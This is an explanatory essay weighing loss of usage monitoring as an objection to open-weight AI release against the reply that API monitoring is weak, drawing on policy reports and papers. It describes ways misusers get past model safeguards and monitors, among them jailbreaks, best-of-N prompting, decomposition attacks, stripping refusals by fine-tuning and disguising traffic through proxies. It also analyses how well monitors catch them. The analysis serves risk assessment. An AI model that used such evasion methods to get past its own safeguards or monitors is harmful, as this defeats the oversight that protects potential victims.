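# Lost usage monitoring as an objection to open-weight AI release, and the reply that API monitoring is weak

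## What developers can observe when a model is closed, hosted or downloaded

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays under its developer's control, and other people use it through an app or an API, the interface by which software sends requests to a model on a provider's servers. Critics of open release object that the developer can no longer see or stop what people do with the model. Defenders reply that developers of closed models see and stop rather little, so open release gives up less oversight than it seems to. Who can see how a model is used depends mostly on whose computer it runs on.

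A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets their values. Inference is the process of running the trained model on an input to produce a reply. It requires the weights and adequate hardware but nothing further from the developer, and whoever operates the hardware can read the request. People often call downloadable models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls most of them "open-weight" because their developers withhold the training code and data. The difference hardly matters for usage monitoring, since the weights are enough to run the model.

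### One request in four settings

Someone who pastes code into a model and asks it to find security vulnerabilities is making a dual-use request. A programmer checking her own software and an attacker looking for a way into someone else's could use identical wording.

When a user sends a request to the developer's own API, the developer's servers compute the reply. The developer can read both the request and the reply, link them to an account and compare them with earlier requests from that account. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of all API use for up to 30 days. These logs may contain the prompt, the response and the output of classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of misuse. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs.

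When a customer has permission to use a model with nothing stored, Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, according to *Covered Models*, a policy page on the company's most capable models. But the company cannot review that traffic later, and some misuse is visible only in retrospect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get through. For this reason, since June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some organisations. Its staff cannot read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some circumstances, such as after an automated flag.

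Even here the developer sees text and an account, and has to guess the user's purpose. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a provider's view of what its customers end up doing with a model "remains narrow". They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

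A model host is a company that runs models on its servers for customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, does this through a service called Amazon Bedrock. When a customer sends a request to an open-weight model on Bedrock, the request goes to AWS, and the model's developer does not see it. Developers of closed models do not see requests on Bedrock either. AWS runs their models in accounts they cannot access, as it explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, and it does not share any stored content with them.

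How much AWS stores varies by model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out the rules:

- For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what a classifier flags.
- For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only flagged traffic, for the same period.
- OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt from that retention rule.

So if a user sent the question about vulnerable code to gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock, no copy would be stored under these rules. AWS may still run automated abuse detection, and it can suspend a customer who breaks its terms.

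The user can also rent a general-purpose server from a cloud company, copy the weights onto it and run the model there. The cloud company knows who is paying and for how much computing, but it would not ordinarily know which model is running or what anyone has asked it.

When users run a model on their own machines, which is called local inference, no other party handles their requests, so the loss of visibility is complete. This setup is also the hardest to arrange for the strongest models. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so mainly well-resourced actors can misuse them this way. Most other people who want such a model will probably go to a host or a cloud company, so some company will at least be involved in running it.

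### Refusal training, monitoring, moderation and withdrawal

Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one may catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, describes this as defence in depth. Releasing the weights affects each kind of safeguard differently, though arguments about open release often treat them as one thing.

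| Control | Closed model on the developer's API | Open-weight model at a host | Open-weight model on a rented server or the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Present, though jailbreaks can defeat it | Present in the original weights; the host may serve a modified version | Present until someone trains it away |
| Usage monitoring | By the developer | By the host, if it chooses | As a rule, by no one |
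| Moderation | The developer can block a request or suspend an account | The host can do the same | As a rule, no one can |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can pull it or restore an earlier version | The host can drop it; the customer can go elsewhere | No one can recall the copy |

Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so every downloaded copy includes it. Tse and colleagues call it the only mitigation that continues to apply after release, but add that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. A developer can also publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can trivially switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

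Monitoring gives a provider evidence for blocking a request or closing an account, but it doesn't stop anything by itself. Blocking requests and closing accounts are moderation. The distinction matters when someone cites a jailbreak as proof that closed models are no safer than open ones. A jailbreak gets past the refusal training, and possibly a filter, but if the model is served through an API, the prompt may still be in a log that the provider can search later. The provider has no such log when the model runs on a user's laptop.

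A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it from every user at once. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic and apt to encourage self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists other, less drastic powers that a hosting developer has, including limiting the rate of requests, updating safeguards and investigating abuse. The developer loses these powers over every copy that someone downloads.

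### The five properties of open models

Much of the later debate uses terms from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024). Its 25 authors circulated the position paper in February and presented it that summer at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They came from universities, companies and civil society, and several worked at organisations that build or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative.

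Governments were then deciding how to treat such models. A US executive order of October 2023 had directed the Department of Commerce to report on them, the European Union had partly exempted them from its AI Act, and the UK's AI Safety Institute had named them a priority. Nine of the authors had already contributed to Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief that warned against making developers liable for whatever others did with their models.

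A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Kapoor and colleagues call one open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds the code and data or restricts who may use the model (by age, for example) or for what. They call all other models closed. They admit that this two-way split is reductive, but justify it by arguing that many of the risks people attribute to open models arise because the developer gives up exclusive control by releasing the weights.

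They then identify five properties that set open models apart:

1. Broader access. Restrictions on who may obtain the weights are hard to enforce, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023 showed, though cost and expertise still keep some people out.
2. Greater customizability. Users can fine-tune, compress or otherwise alter the model, and can train away its refusals.
3. Local adaptation and inference. Users can run the model on their own hardware without sending data to anyone, which matters in fields such as healthcare and finance.
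4. Inability to rescind access. A developer can ask distributors to stop offering the weights but cannot revoke existing copies.
5. Inability to monitor or moderate usage.

Under the fifth heading, they distinguish three places where inference on an open model may happen: locally, on a personal computer or a cluster the user owns; on a generic computing platform such as Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure; and on a dedicated model host such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. In all three, they write, developers "do not observe inference by default", which makes monitoring and moderation challenging, most of all when inference is local. But dedicated hosts know which models they are running, so developers may be able to coordinate with them on "certain forms of monitoring/moderation".

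The text is milder than its heading. "Inability" here means that the developer sees nothing unless it makes an arrangement with someone who does. The wording also varies between the paper's introduction, which has "weaker monitoring", and its project page at Stanford CRFM, where downstream use "cannot be monitored or moderated". Later writers tend to repeat the stronger version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which starts from the same five properties, gives the fifth as an inability, without qualification, and leaves hosts out of the list.

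Roughly the kind of coordination they had in mind already exists for closed models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require human review of inputs and outputs as a condition of access to their models, and AWS carries out the review without passing the content on. Anthropic can insist on this because AWS cannot offer Claude without its consent. The developer of an open-weight model has less leverage because a host can download the weights like anyone else. A licence could in principle require monitoring, but Kapoor and colleagues themselves describe restrictions on downstream use as hard to enforce.

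The third and fifth properties are also largely the same. When a hospital runs a model on its own servers, this keeps its patients' records from the developer and its requests from any monitor.

### Marginal risk

To show that people can misuse an open model unobserved is not yet to show that releasing it makes anyone less safe. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already pose. They propose six steps for assessing it, adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

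1. Threat identification: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that would be. A lone hacker and a state have different resources.
2. Existing risk, absent open models: establish how much of the harm occurs anyway. Criminals sent targeted phishing emails long before language models.
3. Existing defences, absent open models: describe what already stands in the way, such as spam filters or criminal law.
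4. Evidence of marginal risk: determine what open models add, given that risk and those defences. An email filter may catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. Ease of defending against new risks: consider how defences could adapt, including with the help of open models.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the analysis takes for granted, for example about future capabilities or the falling cost of inference.

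When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies were not enough on their own to demonstrate an increase in risk. They also analyzed two kinds of misuse themselves, with opposite results.

Provider monitoring matters mainly at the fourth step, and only under some baselines. Someone comparing an open image model with Photoshop can ignore API logs, but comparing it with the same model behind an API requires estimating what the provider would have noticed and stopped. The authors warn against assuming that the provider's safeguards work. In this comparison, losing monitoring reduces safety by as much as the monitoring had increased it.

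The framework does not settle whether to release a model. Its authors acknowledge that it has no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, and that it cannot cover risks nobody has thought of.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published the report that the executive order had called for. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) defines marginal risks and benefits as those that widely available weights add to the ones from closed foundation models or other technologies. In practice, NTIA's test is stricter than this definition suggests, because a risk must meet three conditions. It must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from non-AI technologies and from smaller or less capable AI models. Finally, it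 must come from future releases and add to the risk from models whose weights are already public, since a restriction can do little about those models. NTIA considered the last condition most relevant to policies that would restrict the release of weights.

Comparing marginal risks keeps governments from restricting open models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the risks of both need managing. On the evidence available in 2024, NTIA could not conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be.

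The third condition creates a problem because every release raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs, but they caution that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. They recommend that developers also review the cumulative trend periodically.

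## The case that losing usage monitoring is a serious cost

The objection to losing monitoring can hold even if API providers miss most misusers. It requires only that a provider who sees how people use a model can take useful actions that nobody can take with a downloaded copy. Many of these actions come after the model has given a harmful answer.

### What a provider can do with what it sees

Suppose the person who pastes in code and asks for its vulnerabilities is an attacker. On the developer's own API, a classifier may block the request before the model answers, though it may well miss it because the request looks like a programmer's. The developer can still review the account's history and find, for example, that the user submitted code from a dozen unrelated companies and then asked how to delete server logs. It can then suspend the account, warn the companies and tell the police what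 it knows about the customer. It can also work out why the classifier missed the first request and fix the classifier.

If the attacker runs the same model on their own hardware, the developer has no record to investigate. Tse and colleagues list this "loss of visibility" as a misuse risk in its own right. A developer that cannot see deployments cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source, which makes harm harder to prevent and remedy. The host of a closed model can also roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it, and someone misusing the model has good reason not to.

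A developer that hosts a model can cut off access to it without knowing who its users are. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have stopped anyone who already had a copy from using it.

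Monitoring also provides evidence about risk. Casper and colleagues note that when nobody can track how a model spreads and is used, researchers find it harder to study the risks, weigh harms against benefits and work out where to intervene. This affects any estimate of marginal risk, because a lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. However, closed providers tell the public little about what they find. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure of one disrupted surveillance operation leaves it unclear whether its classifiers helped.

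### Judging an account afterwards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the 2024 position paper on open foundation models, made a concession to the critics about two weeks after it came out. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) mostly argues against relying on the model itself to prevent misuse, since a model asked for a persuasive email lacks the context to determine whether the email is for phishing. They expected open and closed releases to differ little in safety for many kinds of misuse. But they called the ability to monitor queries and identify malicious use afterward a "notable potential safety advantage" of closed models, and a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model.

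They gave three reasons why investigating an account is easier than screening single queries. An investigator deciding whether an account has broken the rules may have hundreds of queries to go on instead of one. If an attack has already happened, such as a disinformation campaign using text from the model, it may be evidence of what the user intended. And a patient human analyst can make finer distinctions than an automated system that has to decide in real time.

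Seeing several of an account's queries instead of one can greatly strengthen the evidence that it belongs to an attacker. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is one attacker's account for every 10,000 ordinary ones, and that a certain kind of query is three times as likely to come from any given attacker as from any given ordinary user. One such query raises the odds that the account is an attacker's from 1 to 10,000 to 3 to 10,000, which is far too low to justify a suspension. Ten such queries, if each counted as independent evidence, would multiply the original odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, bringing them to roughly six to one.

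Real queries are not independent. A penetration tester, paid by companies to try to break into their systems, may send hundreds of queries that look just like an attacker's, and seeing more of them will not help the provider tell the two apart. The provider then needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a contract or a victim's report. A long history helps most when legitimate users are unlikely to have a similar one.

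Narayanan and Kapoor added that the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter some attackers. Deterrence depends on what people believe about their chances of getting caught, so even monitoring that misses a fair amount of misuse could deter some of them. But they called this advantage "potential" because developers in 2024 disclosed so little that there was no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, and they wanted the comparison made separately for each type of misuse. They also thought the main defences belonged further downstream, in tools such as email scanners, which work equally well whichever model the attacker used. The better those defences are against a given misuse, the less protection is lost when the provider can't monitor usage.

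### Removable safeguards and permanent copies

Users can get around the safeguards of closed models too, as NTIA acknowledged in its 2024 report. They can look up jailbreaks online or, with more skill, weaken a model's refusals through a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train a closed model further on their own data. Either way, they have to go through the provider, which can moderate the data they send and add safety-promoting examples to the fine-tuning. NTIA found that these measures "do not reliably work" on models with widely available weights. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need the provider and can leave the measures out.

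NTIA described technical understanding of how well different safeguards work as limited, and said only that those available to closed models might add significantly more protection. It also noted that open weights can weaken closed models. People can experiment on an open model to find attacks that work on a closed one, because the two can share properties. The closed model's provider might notice this trial and error on its own API but cannot see it on someone else's machine.

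Losing usage monitoring matters more because people can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Some misusers don't need to do this themselves, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, as Tse and colleagues describe. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material.

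With a closed model, some attackers get past an identity check and some of those find a jailbreak, but monitoring may still detect a few of them. Publishing the weights removes all of these protections at once, at least on hardware the user controls. Bad actors have access by default, and they can fine-tune away the refusals and switch off any classifier. Plans for defending against AI misuse that rely on these measures can therefore fail completely for open models, even if they work well for closed ones.

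One answer is that closed models will be so far ahead that whoever controls them can neutralise threats from open ones. This relies heavily on a short lead, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

Losing usage monitoring is more serious because a release is permanent. When someone jailbreaks a closed model, the provider may later fix the vulnerability. An attacker with the weights can keep trying in private until a jailbreak works, and it will keep working on that copy. If someone discovers a dangerous use a year after release, the developer cannot check who has already tried it or stop them from continuing.

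Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the closed model's safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk. They acknowledge that the difference is less clear in practice, since customers can use fine-tuning APIs to override the safeguards of hosted models too.

### Monitoring by hosts

Defenders of open release can accept much of this and still argue that others can take over part of the monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. When people use an open-weight model through a host, this could give the host nearly all the oversight the developer would have had, including access to an account's history and the power to suspend the account.

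A host could monitor for misuse without keeping everything its customers write. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) outlines an automated system that retains and inspects specific logs only when a high-precision classifier detects signs of particular kinds of misuse. A cloud company could also look for unusual amounts of computation, since searching code for vulnerabilities may benefit from a lot of it. It is uncertain whether such a search would stand out from ordinary use.

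The obstacles are privacy and coverage. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users more directly than monitoring training runs. Checking customers' identities is also harder when requests arrive in huge numbers, many of them from other programs. A rule covering only the largest cloud companies would miss much of the use of open-weight models.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model, in August 2026. Under its licence, an organisation that wants to offer the model as a service must undergo a security review only if its annual revenue exceeds $10 billion, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. A misuser who wanted to avoid attention could pick a smaller host.

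Heavier duties on hosts could reduce monitoring. The US government has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. If it did, hosts might well drop the models rather than monitor them. Some of their customers would then probably move to foreign hosts or their own hardware, where American authorities would see less.

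### Staged release

A developer can also monitor usage before it publishes the weights. In a staged release, it first offers the model to selected users or through an API, watches what they do, and adjusts the safeguards or the release plan. Casper and colleagues recommend this, and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) includes it among the techniques in its 2025 assessment, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

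Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security vulnerabilities than planned. By Z.AI's own figures, the model scored slightly higher than the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, but was weaker than both at exploiting them. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API. Z.AI published the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, on 28 August.

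A trial period like this can reveal unexpected uses and weak safeguards while the developer can still act on them, and it might even persuade the developer not to release the weights. But two weeks is short, and an attacker who expects the weights to be released has good reason to wait until then, when the developer can no longer see new misuse.

Split deployment would avoid that cut-off by keeping some of the model's layers on the developer's server, so nobody could run the model without contacting the developer. But the constant communication slows the model down, and researchers do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers. A model released this way would also not be open-weight in the usual sense.

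Staging seems to have been rare until recently. In 2025, Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models and model families, including Z.AI's earlier GLM-4.5, and found no mention of staging. They caution that developers may not report everything they do.

### Tracing copies and outputs

Researchers can try to trace copies of a released model by hiding a watermark in its weights, or by comparing two sets of weights to infer whether one model descends from the other. This can help enforce a licence or identify the model behind an incident. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which people can evade with some effort but which is still useful. But routine changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make current watermarks undetectable, and Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all the models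 on a platform like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Tracing a model's ancestry also doesn't identify the person who used it.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) considers a regulator who wants to know how widely people use an open image model to make child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images. The regulator can look at download counts and at sample images that users upload. If the developer asks for contact details before each download, it has a record of who obtained the model but not of what they did with it. Watermarks let the developer track images that circulate, but not images that people make and keep private.

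None of these substitutes covers local inference. A host sees only the requests that reach it, a staged release shows only what people do before the weights are published, and tracing needs a model or an image that somebody has shared. To see how people use a model on their own machines, someone would have to monitor those machines, which would take away the confidentiality that leads hospitals and banks to run models locally.

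The UK AI Security Institute puts more weight on safeguards that don't depend on monitoring users, especially filtering harmful material out of the training data. In its research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was in some cases more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. It is less clear that filtering can help with dual-use requests like the one about vulnerable code. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can limit skills such as offensive hacking, which overlap closely with those defenders need.

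## The reply that API monitoring is too weak for its loss to matter

Defenders of open release don't need a substitute for provider monitoring if providers catch so few misusers that losing it changes little. Set out in full, the reply runs:

1. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, but nobody can monitor a copy on a user's own hardware.
2. Monitoring stops or deters few of the people who intend harm, because their requests often look legitimate and because they can evade detection.
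3. Losing a safeguard reduces safety only by as much as the safeguard had increased it.
4. Losing usage monitoring therefore adds little risk.

Critics accept the first premise, and the third is hard to dispute. The disagreement is about the second, and about how few misusers monitoring must stop for its loss not to matter. Stopping one in ten might be worth a lot if they are bioterrorists, even if it may not be for spammers.

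### Requests whose content does not show their purpose

Kapoor and colleagues asked ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, to find vulnerabilities in a function from Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small devices. Someone had recently reported a security flaw in the function, and both models spotted it. The function copies data into memory without checking that it will fit. The request doesn't show whether the person asking wants to repair Zephyr or attack it, so a closed model's provider faces what Kapoor and colleagues call "a nontrivial classification problem" in deciding whether the request is misuse.

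A better classifier would not solve this problem if it read only the request, because the provider would still have to either block both the programmer and the attacker or serve both.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument about phishing in *AI safety is not a model property*. The harmful part of a phishing email is usually the attachment or the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The text might just be about an urgent deadline, so a model would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing phishing emails. Propagandists can also ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context themselves.

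The problem is less serious where a provider can reasonably refuse a whole category of requests. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever the user's purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor at first said the same of nonconsensual intimate imagery, then corrected themselves, because a model can't detect whether the person pictured has consented. But they thought it reasonable for a developer to refuse all requests for nude images, as many do, since this burdens legitimate users much less than refusing to write emails would. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objected to their title on similar grounds, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

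This first argument for the reply is strong for single requests but weaker for whole accounts, because an account's history can supply some of the missing context.

### Evasion and missing evidence

Some misusers disguise what they want. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a clearly harmful question into a series of mundane technical ones. A provider can refuse the original question, but refusing every mundane one would make the model useless to biologists. Users can also invent a context. Eric Rescorla, an internet security specialist, gives the example of a user who asks for a scene in a novel in which a persuasive character emails someone to request her credit card details. His *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) describes an arms race between providers and the people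 who devise such jailbreaks, which he doubts will end soon.

Misuse can also go unnoticed in the volume of ordinary traffic. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of training models on Claude's outputs without permission. According to Rescorla, they used networks of proxies to hide where their queries came from, and mixed those queries with innocuous ones. One of the companies, Moonshot AI, accounted for more than three million exchanges. By comparison, OpenAI was reportedly handling over two billion queries a day in 2025. Rescorla thinks providers probably can't exclude all disguised traffic of this kind.

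The same episode also counts against the reply. Anthropic's monitoring did not keep these campaigns out, but it was good enough for Anthropic to find them, estimate their size and name the companies it held responsible.

Evading API monitoring also takes effort, because someone has to find a jailbreak that still works, split up the task or keep opening new accounts. Publishing the weights removes the need to evade monitoring. Kapoor and colleagues note that Musser's 2023 study of disinformation compared the cost of avoiding monitoring on closed models with the cost of using open ones.

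The third reason is that providers publish little evidence that monitoring works. In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor knew of one small exception, a blog post on how Microsoft and OpenAI had disrupted hacking groups. The lack of evidence is a good reason to distrust confident claims about monitoring, but it doesn't show that monitoring fails. Providers may withhold evidence partly to avoid teaching attackers what they can detect.

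### Who makes the stronger claim

Kapoor and colleagues make a weaker claim than the reply requires. They write that closed models "can be better monitored" for misuse, and they doubt only that providers will reliably identify it. An unreliable provider could miss most misuse and still catch enough of it to matter.

The technology industry's main statement in favour of open models is also more cautious than the reply. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that relying solely on closed models is "not inherently safe", because such models can be breached, misused or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. That leaves open how much the provider can detect.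 OpenAI and Google both signed the letter and both run closed models, so it is unlikely to mean that monitoring is pointless.

Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a post that his company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), he still counted the difficulty of monitoring their use among their risks.

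Rescorla comes closest to the stronger claim. He calls the guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective", thinks it unclear how well they can distinguish security research from an attack, and concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. But by guardrails he mainly means refusal training and filters, and he says much less about reviewing and suspending accounts. He also limits his conclusion to sophisticated or well-funded users, and it depends heavily on their ability to use open models instead.

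### Two kinds of misuse with opposite results

Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection and considerable for digitally altered intimate images made without consent.

The difficulty of classifying requests was only one of their reasons for the first result. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program many unusual inputs to find what breaks it, and Metasploit, a free framework for penetration testing. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models. Defenders could use the models too, and researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzing tool. Someone who thought provider monitoring worked well might still have accepted most of this analysis.

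The result also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look less reliable in 2026. Rescorla cites Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and says that researchers have demonstrated similar capabilities with existing open-weight models. He thinks the situation currently favours attackers. Because the result was based on the models of early 2024, it can't settle what a release would add now.

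People had also used Photoshop to make fake intimate images for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. But users could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise could use it, often on a phone or laptop. Developers of closed image models could enforce a ban on such images, but users of open models could easily get around one. The paper cited several real incidents.

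The reply works better for bug-finding than for intimate images. A provider that refuses all sexual images doesn't have to work out each user's purpose, and the typical offenders, individuals making such images of people they know, may not be skilled at evasion.

### How much weak monitoring is worth

An illustration with invented numbers shows how far the conclusion follows from weak monitoring. Suppose that N people want to misuse a model, and that a share s of them already have an equally capable model that nobody monitors. If the developer keeps the new model closed, monitoring deters a share δ of the others, and the provider stops a share d of the attempts by those who go ahead. If the developer publishes the weights, assume that everyone succeeds. The release then adds this many successful misusers:

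Added successes = N(1 − s)[1 − (1 − δ)(1 − d)]

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model and have no alternative to it. Monitoring deters 30 of them, and the provider stops a fifth of the other 70, so 56 succeed. This monitoring is weak by most standards, but publishing the weights would let the remaining 44 succeed too.

| Already have an equal, unmonitored model (s) | Deterred (δ) | Attempts stopped (d) | Added successes per 100 |
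|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 44 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Evasion lowers only d. Even if everyone who tries gets past the provider, the release adds 30 successes, because 30 people would otherwise not have tried. If word spread that nobody gets caught, those people might lose their fear over time, and δ would fall too. But to conclude from the weakness of monitoring alone that its loss doesn't matter, a defender has to show that both d and δ are close to zero, and jailbreaks and decomposition attacks directly affect only d.

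The formula counts every success equally, although the few people who evade a monitor may be the most dangerous. It leaves out anyone who would first attempt misuse because a free, private model was available. It also counts successful uses of a model, which may not lead to harm. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard constraints on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse include practical expertise, laboratory access, materials and equipment. Where those constraints hold, few of the 44 would get as far as an attack, and losing monitoring would matter less.

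### Repeated queries and verified users

Even a monitor that misses almost every harmful query can stop someone who needs to send many. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, works through a case involving biological weapons. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 dangerous queries, and the monitor has only a 5% chance of catching each one while sending one in a thousand harmless queries to human reviewers. The chance of getting all 100 past the monitor is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the provider catches the attacker 99.4% of the time.

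This result holds only if a single detection ends the attempt, which is why Redwood Research combines monitoring with passport checks, permanent bans and referral to the FBI. The chances of detection also have to be roughly independent, but a jailbreak that fools the monitor once might fool it every time. Redwood Research's answer is to run several different monitors and ban people caught experimenting with jailbreaks.

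The number of queries an attacker needs also matters a great deal. If ten good answers were enough for the attacker, the same monitor would catch them only about 40% of the time. Redwood Research acknowledges that a model whose occasional answers were extremely helpful would pose a different problem, though it thinks this is less likely. It also says that its approach does nothing for open models.

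Redwood Research expected that monitoring could be less reliable for hacking, because it thought a model would mostly make hackers' labour cheaper and the damage would build up over a very large number of queries. This reasoning is less reassuring if a model can find serious vulnerabilities by itself.

A weak monitor probably stops mainly less skilled people, who don't know how to split up a question or find a working jailbreak. They may be most of the offenders who use AI to make intimate images. The same monitor might do very little against a state's hacking group.

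Wybitul proposes handling the dual-use problem with credential checks, so that the provider doesn't have to guess the user's purpose from the text. A classifier would only have to identify the subject of the model's output, and the provider would then check whether the user has the credentials for that subject. Users would need no credentials for everyday questions or general programming. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, they would need proof of affiliation with an institution, which a third party would check. In borderline cases the model would still answer, but the provider would keep fuller logs and review them afterwards.

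With such a system, a provider could treat two people differently even if they sent the same request. Wybitul admits problems with privacy, unequal access and false positives. A self-employed programmer might have no institution to vouch for her, and an attacker might steal a vetted researcher's account. There are already signs of unequal access. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, a September 2026 report for Scientific American, Hall quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster as saying that some providers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

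Verification requires someone to control access to the model, so a developer that publishes the weights gives up this option too, along with any later improvement in monitoring. If better methods raised the share of attempts stopped in the first example from 0.2 to 0.6, keeping the model closed would prevent 72 successes instead of 44. A developer that releases the weights because monitoring is weak today can't take them back when monitoring improves. Defenders can answer that, by then, more people will have an equally capable open model anyway.

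### Capable open models already exist

That answer is the defenders' best fallback, and it doesn't depend on monitoring being weak. If every would-be misuser already has an equally capable, unmonitored model, s is 1 and a further release adds nothing, even if the provider would have caught them all.

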